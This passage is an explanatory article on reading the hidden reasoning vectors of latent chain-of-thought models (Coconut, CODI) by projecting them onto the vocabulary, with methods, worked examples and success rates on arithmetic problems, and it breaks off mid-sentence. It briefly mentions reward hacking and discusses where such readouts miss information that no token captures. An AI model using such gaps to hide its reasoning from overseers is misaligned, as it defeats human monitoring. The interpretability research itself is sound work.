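# Reading continuous chain-of-thought vectors through the output vocabulary

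## How Coconut and CODI reason in vectors instead of words

In continuous chain of thought, or latent reasoning, a language model works through a problem without writing down the steps. Most reasoning models write out their intermediate steps before they answer, which produces an explicit, readable chain of thought. A latent reasoning model instead takes the vector of numbers that it would normally turn into a word and uses it as its next input. After a few rounds of this, it writes the answer in ordinary text.

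Reasoning in vectors is appealing partly because it is faster. On grade-school arithmetic, GPT-2 Small (a 124-million-parameter model from 2019) needs about 25 tokens to write out its reasoning, while a latent version uses six vectors and two markers. A vector can also hold more than a word can, such as several candidate next steps at once, though researchers dispute whether current models do this.

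Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) point out in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* that written reasoning does not always reflect how a model reached its answer. It has still helped people notice misbehaviour such as reward hacking, where a model finds a way to score well without doing the task as intended. Latent reasoning produces no text to check, so an overseer needs some way to read the vectors.

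The simplest way to read a continuous chain-of-thought vector is to find the vocabulary tokens it scores highest, a method called vocabulary projection or the logit lens. The results depend heavily on how the model learned to produce these vectors.

### What changes in a single step

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or short numbers. Every token in the vocabulary has an embedding, a fixed list of numbers that represents it at the model's input (768 numbers in GPT-2 Small, 2,048 in Llama-3.2-1B). To produce the next token, the model runs the embeddings of all the tokens so far through its layers. A normalisation step then rescales the output at the last position to give the final hidden vector, which is the same length as an embedding. The model multiplies this vector by its unembedding matrix, which has one row per token, to get a score for each token.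 It converts the scores to probabilities, picks a token, appends that token's embedding to the input and repeats the process.

Picking a token throws something away. Suppose the model gives "8" a probability of 60% and "6" a probability of 30%. Once it has picked "8", the new input is the embedding of "8", and that embedding is the same whether the model was nearly certain or nearly guessing. (Later positions can still look back at the internal states of earlier ones, so the information has not left the model altogether. It just doesn't travel through the new input.)

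*Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) presents Coconut, short for Chain of Continuous Thought, a method that lets a model reason without picking a token at each step. A begin-of-thought marker straight after the question switches the model into latent mode, where its final hidden vector, already normalised, replaces the next token's embedding as input. If the marker is at position *i*, the inputs are e(x₁), …, e(xᵢ), hᵢ, hᵢ₊₁, …, where e(x) is the embedding of a token and h is a final hidden vector. An end-of-thought marker switches the model back to text. Each h that is fed back in is called a latent thought, or latent for short.

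In latent mode the model never converts its hidden state h into a token, and Hao and colleagues leave its next-token prediction undefined there. They note that one can still multiply h by the unembedding matrix to get a score for each token in the vocabulary, and every vocabulary readout of these models depends on this.

Hao and colleagues tried two ways of ending latent mode, a small classifier that decides when to stop and a constant number of latents. Because the two worked about equally well, Hao and colleagues kept the constant number, and six has been the usual choice since then.

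### The problems and their written solutions

Both Coconut and CODI learn from problems that come with a reference solution, the gold trace. Three datasets recur.

The arithmetic dataset is GSM8k-Aug, which researchers made by prompting GPT-4 to expand GSM8k, a collection of grade-school word problems, into 385,620 training examples. They kept the original 1,319 test problems. In a typical example, 30% of a company's 600 employees got a promotion and 10% got a bonus, and the task is to find how many got neither. The gold trace is 600×30/100=180, 600×10/100=60, 180+60=240, 600−240=360.

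The dataset strips the connecting language from that trace and leaves only equations, each inside a pair of double angle brackets. Training on reasoning written only as operands, operators and results does little to encourage a model to keep anything else in its latents, and numbers are among the easiest things to spot in a list of tokens. On GPT-2 Small, CODI solves 43.7% of test problems when trained on the equations, against 35.3% when trained on a version of the dataset with full sentences. Unless a study mentions the full-sentence version, its arithmetic latents come from training on equations.

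The other two datasets contain logic puzzles about invented categories, and their traces consist of short sentences. In PrOntoQA, the solver has to decide whether a statement is true or false. One puzzle lists about two dozen facts, including that Stella is a zumpus, zumpuses are gorpuses, gorpuses are rompuses, rompuses are yumpuses, yumpuses are lorpuses, and lorpuses are floral. The question is whether it is true that Stella is not floral. The solver has to follow this chain, ignore the many irrelevant facts, and answer "False".

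Hao and colleagues built ProsQA as a harder test of planning. Each puzzle asks which of two categories something belongs to. For example, if Tom is a terpus, every terpus is a brimpus, and every brimpus is a lempus, is Tom a lempus or a scrompus? The facts form a graph with an average of 23 nodes and 36 links, and only the correct category can be reached from Tom. The graph has more dead ends than in PrOntoQA. PrOntoQA has 9,000 training puzzles and ProsQA has 17,886, so both are much smaller than the arithmetic set.

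### Coconut removes the text one step at a time

There are no examples of good latents to train on, so Hao and colleagues start with written reasoning and remove it in stages, following a curriculum that earlier work had used to shorten chains of thought.

For arithmetic, Coconut's training replaces each written step with two latents. In the example of the company with 600 employees, the model first learns to write all four equations. In the next stage, two latents replace the first equation and the model writes the other three. Then four latents replace two equations, and six replace three. The last stage keeps the six latents and removes any remaining text, so the model goes straight from the latents to the answer. For the logic puzzles, training replaces each step with one latent, over six stages. Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained their own Coconut models for their 2026 study and used one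 latent per step for Llama on arithmetic too, so a latent at a given position may cover different parts of the reasoning in different Coconut models.

The training loss counts only the text after the latents, not the question or the latents themselves. A latent therefore affects the loss only by making the remaining text easier or harder to predict. The gradient can flow back through the whole chain of latents because no choice of token interrupts it. As Hao and colleagues stress, this objective does not push a latent to summarise the equation it replaced, so any resemblance between the two is a by-product.

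Training in stages is essential. When Hao and colleagues trained GPT-2 on only the last stage, it solved 14.4% of the arithmetic problems, slightly below the 16.5% solved by a model that answers without reasoning. With the full curriculum, it solved 34.1%.

### CODI makes one model its own teacher

Coconut still performed worse than explicit reasoning on arithmetic. *CODI* (Shen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to Coconut's multi-stage curriculum, because whatever a model forgets or only partly learns at one stage carries over to the next. CODI (Continuous Chain-of-Thought via Self-Distillation) instead trains the model in a single stage.

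One network practises two tasks with the same weights. As teacher, it reads the question and learns to write the gold trace and the answer. As student, it reads the question, produces six latents and learns to write the answer. Neither task gives the latents a target. The link between the two comes from a third term in the loss, so that the whole is

loss = α × teacher loss + β × student loss + γ × alignment loss.

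The alignment loss compares the two tasks at one token, the colon in "The answer is:", which comes just before the answer in both runs. Shen and colleagues take the hidden vector at that colon in every layer of the teacher's and student's runs, and average the absolute differences (the L1 distance) over the layers. They block the gradient on the teacher's side, so this term only pulls the student toward the teacher. At the colon, the teacher can attend to a full written solution, while the student can attend only to the question and six latents. To match the teacher, the latents must therefore supply whatever the equations would have supplied.

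On GPT-2 Small, the full CODI method solves 43.7% of the arithmetic problems, compared with 24.5% without the alignment term. Using a separate, frozen teacher lowers accuracy to 27.1%, but also training the student to write equations brings it back up to 42.2%. So the network that produces good latents is also one that can write out the trace. Dilgren and Wiegreffe suspect that Coconut's and CODI's latents are legible partly because both methods train on gold traces, and that models without such training could be harder to read.

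CODI also changes what goes back into the model. Coconut feeds in the latent, which is the final hidden vector, while CODI first passes the latent through a small two-layer network (a multilayer perceptron, or MLP) and another normalisation, then feeds in the resulting projected input. Each position in CODI therefore has two vectors, the latent and the projected input. Shen and colleagues apply their vocabulary readout to the latent, treating it as the model would treat the final vector of an ordinary text token. The MLP contributes little to accuracy (42.5% without it), but anyone decoding a CODI model has to know whether a vector comes from before or after it.

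Shen and colleagues delete the last equation from every teacher trace in CODI, while Coconut's traces keep it. The result of that equation is the answer, and a teacher that has just written it can copy it at the colon. The hidden vector there would then contain a copied number and little of the reasoning behind it. Leaving the last equation in cut accuracy from 43.7% to 31.7%. With that equation removed, CODI's traces for the company problem stop at 240, before the final answer of 360. Its latents should therefore show intermediate values, and the absence of the final answer is not evidence that the readout has failed.

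### Six latents, seven vectors, three ways of counting

With six latents there are seven vectors to read. The model produces the first while processing the begin-of-thought marker, then feeds it and each of the next five back in as input. Processing the sixth latent produces a seventh vector, which isn't fed back because the next input is the end-of-thought marker. Dilgren and Wiegreffe number these vectors from 0 to 6, starting at the begin-of-thought marker. Shen and colleagues label the first by the marker and the rest z₁ to z₆, so the numbering is the same. Other researchers call the marker's vector the first latent, which shifts the numbering by one.

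In an example from Shen and colleagues, Walt walks 4 miles on Monday and six times as far on Tuesday, and by the end of Wednesday he has walked 41 miles in total. Finding Wednesday's distance takes three steps. Tuesday's distance is 4×6=24 miles, the total for Monday and Tuesday is 4+24=28 miles, and Wednesday's distance is 41−28=13 miles.

| Position | Label in CODI | Counting from one | Highest-scoring token |
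|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | begin marker | first | 24 |
| 1 | z₁ | second | `!` |
| 2 | z₂ | third | 28 |
| 3 | z₃ | fourth | `!"` |
| 4 | z₄ | fifth | 28 |
| 5 | z₅ | sixth | `>>` |
| 6 | z₆ | seventh | 28 |

Both intermediate values appear, but the answer, 13, appears only after the model returns to text. The `>>` at position 5 is the closing bracket of an equation in the training traces.

Two studies of CODI agree on which latents store intermediate results, but they number the latents differently. Dilgren and Wiegreffe describe an earlier experiment on a Llama-based CODI model, which found the two intermediate results of three-step problems in the third and fifth latents. *Scratchpad Thinking*, a case study of CODI, reports that "even numbered steps" store numbers while the odd ones compute. The experiment counted from one and the case study follows the z labels, so the experiment's third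 and fifth latents are the case study's steps 2 and 4. They are also positions 2 and 4 when counting from zero.

### How well the models do

The table gives the percentage of test problems that each kind of model got right in Dilgren and Wiegreffe's replication.

| Base model | Method | GSM8k-Aug | PrOntoQA | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | No reasoning | 16.8 | 87.9 | 76.0 |
| | Explicit chain of thought | 41.6 | 99.3 | 74.2 |
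| | Coconut | 33.1 | 99.0 | 98.0 |
| | CODI | 42.2 | 95.1 | 81.6 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | No reasoning | 30.1 | 99.8 | 87.8 |
| | Explicit chain of thought | 59.4 | 99.6 | 95.2 |
| | Coconut | 35.7 | 98.8 | 97.6 |
| | CODI | 56.0 | 93.6 | 99.0 |

CODI comes close to explicit reasoning on arithmetic with both base models, but Coconut does not. In Dilgren and Wiegreffe's replication, the Llama version of Coconut scores 35.7%, almost ten points below a published figure of 45.3%, a gap they attribute to different training settings. Their other arithmetic scores are within about two points of the published ones.

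These models are small, as are nearly all the latent reasoners that anyone has tried to read. Hao and colleagues also trained Coconut on Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters, where it beat answering directly on arithmetic by 5.7 and 1.4 points respectively, much smaller gains than with GPT-2. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reproduces both methods on Qwen3-4B-Instruct.

Coconut scores 98.0% on the logic benchmark ProsQA, compared with 76.0% for a model that answers directly. But Coconut was trained on thousands of gold reasoning traces and the direct model on none, so the gap could come entirely from that training rather than from latent reasoning.

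## How a thought vector is turned into a ranked list of tokens

Reading 24 or 28 out of a latent, as in the example of Walt's walk, requires only the model's own weights. Vocabulary projection applies the last steps of ordinary text generation to a vector that the model would otherwise feed straight back in as input.

### The steps of the readout

1. Take the vector h that leaves the last layer at the chosen latent position.
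2. Apply the model's final normalisation to it.
3. Multiply the result by the unembedding matrix. Token i gets the score sᵢ = uᵢ · h, where uᵢ is its row of the matrix and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding them up.
4. Turn the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, pᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ).
5. Sort the tokens and keep the top k.

The softmax never changes the order of the tokens, so anyone who only needs a ranking can skip step 4. The vectors that Coconut feeds back have already been normalised (step 2). Normalising them again can change the ranking, because the normalisation also multiplies each entry by its own learned factor.

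Dilgren and Wiegreffe print the lists for a problem about Carmen, who solves 3 crosswords at 10 minutes each and 8 sudokus at 5 minutes each. In Coconut on GPT-2 Small, the top token is 30 at position 1, 40 at position 4 and 70 at position 6, which are the three results in the gold trace. The list at position 6 begins 70, 70, 74 and has 370 in tenth place. The two 70s are probably different tokens, since GPT-2's vocabulary has separate entries for a number with and without a space in front.

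The blogger nostalgebraist introduced this method in 2020 as the logit lens (Lopardo, Harish and colleagues, *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*, 2026). A logit is a token's score before the softmax. The method was first used to see how an ordinary GPT-2 prediction develops from layer to layer. *Vocabulary projection* is the broader term. The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) also applies it to single neurons and attention heads, with the logit lens as the best-known form. For latents at the final layer, the two terms refer to the same calculation.

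### Why read at the final layer

In normal use, the unembedding matrix receives only final-layer vectors, and pretraining fitted the two to each other. Coconut passes this same final-layer vector to the next position. Multiplying it by the unembedding matrix gives the tokens that would have been most probable if the model had been generating text at that point.

Latents are less certain to fit the unembedding matrix because they have no target tokens in training. Any match comes from pretraining and from the text the model still learns to write.

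The same calculation works at earlier layers, with that layer's vector in place of the final one. It can give sensible results because each layer adds its output to a running vector instead of replacing it, so a direction that stands for "24" near the end may already stand for "24" a few layers before. Nothing guarantees this. A model could rotate its vectors at every layer, undo the rotations at the end and produce exactly the same text, and the early readouts would be nonsense. Lopardo and colleagues note that intermediate layers often do use a different coordinate system from the final one. *The Latin Substrate* (2026), a study of how models choose between writing systems, restricts its readouts to the last ten layers because earlier ones can be badly calibrated. (Fitted methods such as the tuned lens learn a correction for each layer.)

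Reading earlier layers can show when a value first becomes readable. In *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, Liang and Pan (2026) read a small three-layer CODI model at every layer and position to find where each intermediate value appears. They then average the probabilities over the layers, so their figures are not directly comparable with a final-layer readout. An early reading may also have no bearing on the output. *PatchLens* (2026) warns that later layers may overwrite a token that ranks first at layer 10, and that information the model relies on may never reach the top of a list.

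### Finding the nearest token instead

A latent serves as an input as well as an output, so another natural question is which token's embedding it most resembles. Nearest-token decoding names the token whose embedding e is closest to h. There are two common ways of measuring closeness:

- Cosine similarity, h · e / (‖h‖ ‖e‖), depends only on the angle between the vectors. The double bars stand for length, and a higher value means a closer match.
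- Euclidean distance, ‖h − e‖, is the straight-line distance between the vectors' endpoints. A lower value means a closer match.

Expanding the squared distance shows how these relate to the dot product that vocabulary projection uses:

‖h − e‖² = ‖h‖² − 2h · e + ‖e‖²

For a given latent h, ‖h‖² is the same for every token, so the nearest token by Euclidean distance is the one whose embedding e has the largest h · e − ½‖e‖². If all embeddings have the same length, ½‖e‖² is also the same for every token, and dividing by ‖e‖, as cosine similarity does, doesn't change the order. Dot product, cosine similarity and Euclidean distance then rank the tokens identically, provided they use the same set of token vectors.

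The methods can disagree when the lengths differ. Suppose a vocabulary has two tokens with embeddings A = (3, 0) and B = (1, 1), and the latent is h = (2, 1.5). The table compares the results for h and 10h.

| Method | A, with h = (2, 1.5) | B | Choice | A, with h = (20, 15) | B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dot product | 6 | 3.5 | A | 60 | 35 | A |
| Cosine similarity | 0.80 | 0.99 | B | 0.80 | 0.99 | B |
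| Euclidean distance | 1.80 | 1.12 | B | 22.67 | 23.60 | A |

The latent points in almost the same direction as B, so cosine similarity ranks B first at either length. The dot product ranks A first because A is longer. Euclidean distance ranks B first until h exceeds 1.4 times its original length, then ranks A first. As h grows, h · e grows with it while ½‖e‖² stays fixed, so the Euclidean ranking approaches the dot-product ranking.

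Real embeddings differ in length. Lopardo and colleagues plotted the lengths in OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, early in its training. Embedding length increased with a token's frequency in English text up to about 10,000 occurrences, then fell. So when a latent points equally closely towards a rare token and a fairly common one, the dot product will tend to rank the common one higher, while cosine similarity will rank them equally.

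### What the final normalisation does to length

The final normalisation removes any earlier difference in scale. GPT-2 subtracts the mean of the vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation, while Llama divides by their root mean square. Both then multiply each entry by a learned factor, and GPT-2 also adds a learned offset.

If (2, 1.5) and (20, 15) were raw outputs of the last layer, Llama's normalisation without its learned factors would turn both into about (1.13, 0.85). B would then rank first by Euclidean distance in both cases, and A would still rank first by dot product.

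Without its learned factors and offset, the normalisation would also give every final vector in GPT-2 Small a length of √768, or about 27.7. The calculation doesn't match this length to the lengths of the token embeddings, so a reading based on Euclidean distance still depends on how the two compare, and so does any measurement of how far latents drift from the embeddings.

### One matrix or two

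Vocabulary projection compares a latent with the rows of the unembedding matrix, while nearest-token decoding compares it with the input embeddings. These vectors are the same in models with tied embeddings and learned separately in models with untied embeddings.

GPT-2 ties its input and output embeddings in every size that *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) examined, including GPT-2 Small. *Model-Aware Tokenizer Transfer* (2025) reports that Llama 3.2 1B and 3B tie them but Llama 3.1 8B does not. PyTorch's documentation for *llama3_2_1b* also lists tying as the default. Qwen3-4B ties them too, according to Lopardo and colleagues. Nearly all published readouts of Coconut and CODI therefore come from tied models.

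In a tied model, cosine comparison with the token embeddings and vocabulary projection can rank tokens differently only because the embeddings differ in length. Dilgren and Wiegreffe treat the two as the same method. The worked example shows that this is exact only for embeddings of equal length, although the two ranked lists will often overlap.

In an untied model, the readouts can differ completely. Lopardo and colleagues compared each token's input embedding with its output row in an untied version of OLMo-1B and found an average cosine similarity of 0.012, so the two are almost perpendicular. Fitting the best linear map from one matrix to the other raised the average only to 0.574. In *Representational Capacity*, Guha (2026) also finds the two largely perpendicular in several other untied models. A latent in such a model could score "24" highest and still be very different from the input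 embedding of "24".

That is a problem when feeding hidden vectors back into an untied model. *SkillMem* (2026) describes a solution from LatentMAS, a system in which several language models exchange hidden vectors. LatentMAS multiplies each final vector by W⁺_out W_in, where W_in and W_out are the input and output matrices and ⁺ marks the pseudoinverse, the closest equivalent of an inverse for a matrix that isn't square. In effect, this expresses the vector as a mixture of output rows and then builds the same mixture from input embeddings. When the matrices are tied and no dimension is redundant, the vector stays the same. Coconut has no such step and relies on training to make its latents usable as inputs.

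Tying also affects what the shared rows represent. Lopardo and colleagues compared the matrix of a tied OLMo-1B with the two matrices of the untied version, again after fitting a linear map. The tied matrix was closer to the output matrix (0.719) than to the input matrix (0.525), because the output side supplies most of the training signal early in training. The token embeddings of GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B are probably also shaped more for predicting the next token than for representing the current one. If so, even a nearest-token readout of these models mostly compares a latent with embeddings shaped for prediction.

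### Numbers that take more than one token

Each entry in the list is a single token, but many numbers in school arithmetic take more than one. The tokeniser, which cuts text into tokens, splits decimals, percentages and most long numbers. In Llama 3's vocabulary no token has more than three digits, so 1,440 takes at least two tokens. The tokeniser also splits invented words in the logic puzzles, such as "zumpus".

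When Dilgren and Wiegreffe search for a known trace, they let the first non-zero whole-number token stand for the full number, so finding "5" counts as finding 0.5. This recovers some values that the readout would otherwise miss, but it cannot distinguish 0.5 from 5.

A search can fail even when the list looks right. In one of their examples, 30% of 120 baby watermelons are ready to harvest, and the gold trace writes the percentage as 30/100. In the list for Coconut's first latent, 30 ranks second but 100 is missing, so the search rejects the trace even though the 30 probably stands for 30%.

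In another problem, the task is to find how much Grayson earns from recycling in four weeks, and the gold trace includes the steps 6 + 15 = 21 and 21 × 4 = 84. The lists include 210 and 2100 but never 21. Dilgren and Wiegreffe suggest that the latent may hold 21 and the projection may be garbling it. They also consider that the model may have computed (6 + 15) × 4 in one step, without needing to store 21. We can't tell from the lists alone which explanation is right.

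A later experiment that reads steps without a gold trace uses only problems in which every number is a single token and no number occurs twice. This leaves 460 of the 1,194 test problems with complete traces. Because these problems suit the method, the results may not carry over to problems with decimals or larger numbers.

### Information that no token picks up

A latent can also contain information that doesn't correspond to any token. Suppose the two-token vocabulary had a third dimension in which both embeddings are zero, so that A = (3, 0, 0) and B = (1, 1, 0). The final vectors (2, 1.5, 0) and (2, 1.5, 40) would get the same scores, 6 and 3.5. Cosine similarity and Euclidean distance would also each rank the tokens in the same order for both vectors. Yet the model could use the 40 when the vector was fed back in as input.

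Real vocabularies have tens of thousands of tokens spread over every dimension, so a direction is unlikely to be completely invisible in this way. More often, it will shift many scores slightly without lifting any token into the top ten. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) relates this to the singular values of the output matrix, which measure how much the matrix scales vectors along each of a set of perpendicular directions. A large change in the latent along a direction with a small singular value barely affects the scores.

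Models may also have far more directions than tokens. Guha estimates that DeepSeek R1, a large reasoning model, has room for about a billion nearly perpendicular directions, while a typical vocabulary has 30,000 to 130,000 tokens. Guha warns that the absolute figures are unreliable, and the method gives no estimate for most tied models. An unreadable latent may therefore be empty or hold something that no token represents.

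### How many tokens to count

A top-k list always has k entries, whether or not they mean anything. In one of Dilgren and Wiegreffe's examples from CODI on GPT-2, Terry eats 2 yogurts a day for 30 days. The first two entries in the list at position 0 are both 60, the correct intermediate value, but the third is "video", which has no apparent connection to the problem.

A larger k includes more correct values but also more chance matches. If each of the seven lists for a problem held ten different numbers drawn at random from 1 to 100, any given number would appear in at least one list 52% of the time. With only the top token from each list, the figure would be 7%. Shen and colleagues count a value as found if it is in the top five, while Dilgren and Wiegreffe use the top ten, so their success rates are not directly comparable.

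Dilgren and Wiegreffe tested whether keeping ten tokens per position was so generous that traces would often appear by chance. For each problem, they searched the lists for five gold traces of the same length from other problems. Even when they let numbers in the question fill in for missing operands, at least one of the five turned up in only 2% to 8% of cases, so lists of this size rarely produce whole traces by chance. The test is less informative about single numbers, which are much easier to match by chance than several numbers in the right order.

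The same k can also cover very different shares of the probability. In Coconut on both base models and in CODI on GPT-2, the top ten tokens hold at least 90% of the probability for the median problem. In CODI on Llama-3.2-1B, reaching that share takes about 5,000 tokens, roughly 4% of the vocabulary. Dilgren and Wiegreffe used ten for all four models for consistency. A number in CODI-Llama's top ten ranks above nearly every other token, but it may have very little probability.

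Another way to describe the spread is the effective number of tokens, 2^H, where H is the entropy of the distribution in bits. If 22 tokens were equally likely and the rest impossible, 2^H would be 22. *Lapras* (2026), which trains a latent reasoner for time-series data, reports about 22 effective tokens per latent in one worked example and interprets this as each latent keeping several possible continuations open.

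A wide spread of probabilities may mean that the latent encodes several candidate tokens, or only that it fits the unembedding matrix poorly, because training does not make the probabilities at a latent position match any real odds. The spread also depends on the vector's length. In the two-token example, scores of 6 and 3.5 give A a probability of 92%. A vector ten times as long in the same direction would give A almost 100%, and one a tenth as long would give it 56%.

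### Before or after CODI's extra network

For CODI, vocabulary projection suits the latent, which an MLP then turns into the projected input. The model never multiplies the projected input by the unembedding matrix in normal use, so it makes more sense to compare the projected input with the input embeddings.

The latent and the projected input can give different lists, even with tied embeddings, because the projection network can change both direction and length. Shen and colleagues suggest that the network improves accuracy by helping the model tell latents from ordinary tokens. If they are right, the projected input may resemble token embeddings less than the latent does, and a number that can't be found in the projected input could still be in the latent.

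## How often the expected numbers appear on grade-school arithmetic problems

The claim that latents hold the steps of a written solution began with a few printed examples. Later counts over many problems range from 8% to 97%, depending on the model, which problems are counted and what has to appear in the lists.

### Two early examples

Hao and colleagues decoded one latent on one arithmetic problem, using a Coconut model with a single latent per written step. The answer to the problem is 3 × 3 × 60 = 540. The first latent (position 0) decoded to tokens such as "180", " 180" (with a leading space), and "9". These numbers are the first results of two obvious routes to the answer, 3 × 60 = 180 and 3 × 3 = 9. They concluded that the latent encodes a distribution over different solutions.

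The numbers fit the problem well, but the list doesn't prove that the model is representing both routes. The model might represent only the route through 180 and still give 9 a fairly high score because 9 is a plausible number to write next.

In a longer example from CODI, Shen and colleagues decoded all the latents for a problem whose answer is 9 and found three intermediate results, 20, 7 and 27. The latents between these had top tokens that looked meaningless. Shen and colleagues suggest that these latents are placeholders, or transitional states in which the model is still computing the next result.

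They also listed the ten tokens each latent attends to most, and often found the operands among them. For example, the latent that decodes to 7 attends to a 1 and a 7, which they interpret as the step 1 × 7 = 7. This is weak evidence, because a latent that copied the 7 would look the same. The 27 is better evidence, because it is the sum of the two results before it.

Examples like these show that the readout sometimes works, but not how often, especially since researchers tend to publish the successful ones.

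### CODI's count of intermediate results

To test whether the pattern was general, Shen and colleagues compared the decoded values with the intermediate results in the reference solution for every problem that CODI answered correctly. A value counted as a match if it was among the top five tokens. The match rate was 97.1% for problems with one step, 83.9% for two and 75.0% for three.

"Steps" here probably means intermediate results, which exclude the last equation because it gives the answer. Shen and colleagues present Walt's walk as a two-step problem, although its solution has three equations, and they describe the 97.1% as the rate for problems with only one intermediate result. Other researchers count the last equation, so a two-step problem in this table would have three steps by their count.

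It is less clear what the percentages are percentages of. They could be the share of problems in which every intermediate result appeared, or the share of individual results that appeared. For problems with one result the two are the same, but with three they come apart:

- If 75.0% is the share of problems, then about 91% of the individual results must have appeared, assuming that each one appears or fails to appear independently of the others.
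- If 75.0% is the share of individual results, then all three appeared together in only about 42% of problems, on the same assumption.

Shen and colleagues don't report a chance rate either. In the CODI examples, about four of the seven positions produce numbers. If each of those lists held five random numbers from 1 to 100, a given value would appear in at least one of them 19% of the time. Chance therefore can't explain a rate of 97.1%, although it may add a little to all three figures.

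The restriction to correct answers matters more. CODI on GPT-2 solves 43.7% of the test problems, so if the table is for that model, it leaves out more than half of the problems.

A further experiment suggests that CODI gets more from its latents than the decoded numbers. Shen and colleagues trained GPT-2 to write out only the numbers that CODI's latents decode to, so its reasoning for the example above would be "20, 7, 27". This model solved 34.0% of the problems. Adding the operators raised that to 35.7%, still eight points below CODI. The gap may not come from unreadable content in the latents, since only CODI was trained to match a teacher's hidden vectors. But if the latents only passed on those numbers, one would expect the two models to perform about equally.

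### Searching for a whole solution

Matching intermediate results leaves out the operands and doesn't test whether the numbers appear in a sensible order. Dilgren and Wiegreffe therefore wrote a backtracking search that looks for a complete gold trace in the lists, starting from the answer and working back to the numbers in the question.

An example is the problem about Carmen's 3 crosswords and 8 sudokus, which has the gold trace 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40, 30 + 40 = 70. The table gives the first-ranked token at each position for Coconut on GPT-2, and any numbers from the trace that rank second, third or tenth.

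| Position | Top token | Other numbers from the trace |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | answer marker | 3 (second), 10 (third), 30 (tenth) |
| 1 | 30 | |
| 2 | end-of-text marker | |
| 3 | answer marker | 5 (second), 8 (third) |
| 4 | 40 | |
| 5 | answer marker | 30 (second) |
| 6 | 70 | 70 (second, as a separate token) |

The answer marker is the row of hash signs that the model writes just before its answer. The search then goes through these steps:

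1. Turn the trace into a graph in which operands point to results. Here 10 and 3 point to 30, 5 and 8 point to 40, and 30 and 40 point to 70.
2. Check that the final answer, 70, is among the top ten tokens at the place where the model writes its answer. If the model answered correctly, it always is.
3. Put the operands of the last step, 30 and 40, on a list of numbers to find.
4. Go back through the latents from position 6 to position 0. Whenever a number on the list appears in a top ten, cross it off and add its own operands, which must appear at an earlier position. Finding 40 at position 4 adds 5 and 8, and both are at position 3. Finding 30 at position 1 adds 10 and 3, and both are at position 0.
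5. Count the trace as found once all the starting numbers (10, 3, 5 and 8) have a place. If more than one arrangement works, keep the one with the highest-ranked tokens and the earliest positions.

The search ignores operators, because Dilgren and Wiegreffe found that the lists rarely contain them.

They ran a strict version, which requires every operand to appear in the latents, and a lenient version, which also accepts operands from the question. They reasoned that a model can look back at the question and doesn't need to copy its numbers into a latent. All four of Carmen's starting numbers are in the question, so only 30 and 40 have to appear in the latents under the lenient version.

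The lenient version therefore mostly tests for intermediate results. On a one-step problem it may test nothing, because if the model has answered correctly and both operands are in the question, the search succeeds whatever the latents contain.

### How often the search succeeds

Dilgren and Wiegreffe ran the search on the 1,194 test problems whose gold trace ends in the correct answer.

With one gold trace per problem, the strict version found the complete trace in 54% of the problems that Coconut on GPT-2 answered correctly. But many problems have more than one valid solution, and a model that reaches 540 through 180 shouldn't be counted as a failure because the gold trace goes through 9. The MultiChain GSM8k-Aug dataset supplies alternative traces. Adding them gave each problem between one and ten valid traces, with a median of five, and raised the success rate to 65%. Also accepting operands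 from the question raised it to 93%.

For the other three models, CODI on both base models and Coconut on Llama, the strict version found a trace in only 8% to 17% of correctly answered problems, even with the alternatives included. The lenient version found one in 65% to 71%. Dilgren and Wiegreffe attribute the gap to the fact that the latents in these models generally hold the intermediate results without the operands.

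One example from CODI on GPT-2 is a problem about Terry's yogurts, which cost $5 for four. The gold trace is 2 × 30 = 60, 60 ÷ 4 = 15, 5 × 15 = 75. In the lists, 60 ranks first at position 0 and 15 ranks first at positions 2, 4 and 6. The search has to take the operands from the question, so this problem counts as a success only under the lenient version.

The strict version therefore measures whether a model repeats the question's numbers in its latents more than whether its reasoning is readable. Coconut on GPT-2 repeats them and the others mostly don't, but a reader who has the question loses little when they are missing.

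#### Problems the models got wrong

The lenient search also found a gold trace in 24% to 36% of the problems that the models answered incorrectly. On these problems, the search can succeed only if the correct answer is in the top ten at the answer position, which was true in 46.5% to 56.0% of cases, depending on the model. Among those cases, the search succeeded roughly half the time or more.

One of Dilgren and Wiegreffe's examples suggests how a model can hold the right solution and still give the wrong answer. Bailey starts with some money, receives $5 a week for 8 weeks and ends up with $100. She started with $100 − $40 = $60, but Coconut on GPT-2 answers 140. Its lists contain 5 and 8 at position 0, 40 at position 1 and 100 at position 3, and 60 ranks sixth at the answer position, so the search counts the gold trace as found.

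The model apparently added 40 to 100 instead of subtracting it. Dilgren and Wiegreffe suggest that it treated Bailey as losing $5 a week, and they note that 140 ranks higher in the lists than the correct result. But 100 + 40 and 100 − 40 have the same operands, so a search that ignores operators can distinguish them only by their results. The result usually shows which operation the model used when the answer is right, but when the answer is wrong, finding the gold trace may mean only that the model picked the right numbers and combined them incorrectly.

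#### How much could be chance

Dilgren and Wiegreffe also searched for traces from other problems and found them in only 2% to 8% of cases. This is the main evidence that the lists aren't simply long enough to contain any trace, but it may underestimate how often traces match by chance. The search first checks for the trace's final answer at the answer position, and a trace from another problem will usually end in a different number. If the borrowed traces had to pass this check, most would have failed before the search reached the latents. The published pseudocode doesn't show whether they had to pass it.

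In *What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching*, Ouali, Bulat and Tzimiropoulos (2026) used a chance test that doesn't have this problem. They looked only at the top token in each position and replaced the reference values with the same number of random ones. The random values appeared in the right order in at most 0.3% of questions.

Both tests use numbers unrelated to the problem. A harder test would use wrong values computed from the problem's own numbers, such as 10 + 8 = 18 for Carmen. A model that represents the solution only roughly might well rank some of these values highly, and neither test would detect this.

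### Why the search misses some solutions

Even the lenient search fails on 7% of the problems that Coconut on GPT-2 gets right, and on about a third of those that the other models get right. Dilgren and Wiegreffe examined Coconut's failures to see whether the model was reaching correct answers in some unreadable way. They found no sign of this and describe three causes that are more ordinary.

One is that the model uses a valid solution that isn't on file. Rani has ten more crabs than Monic, who has 4 fewer than Bo, and Bo has 40. The gold trace for the total has four steps:

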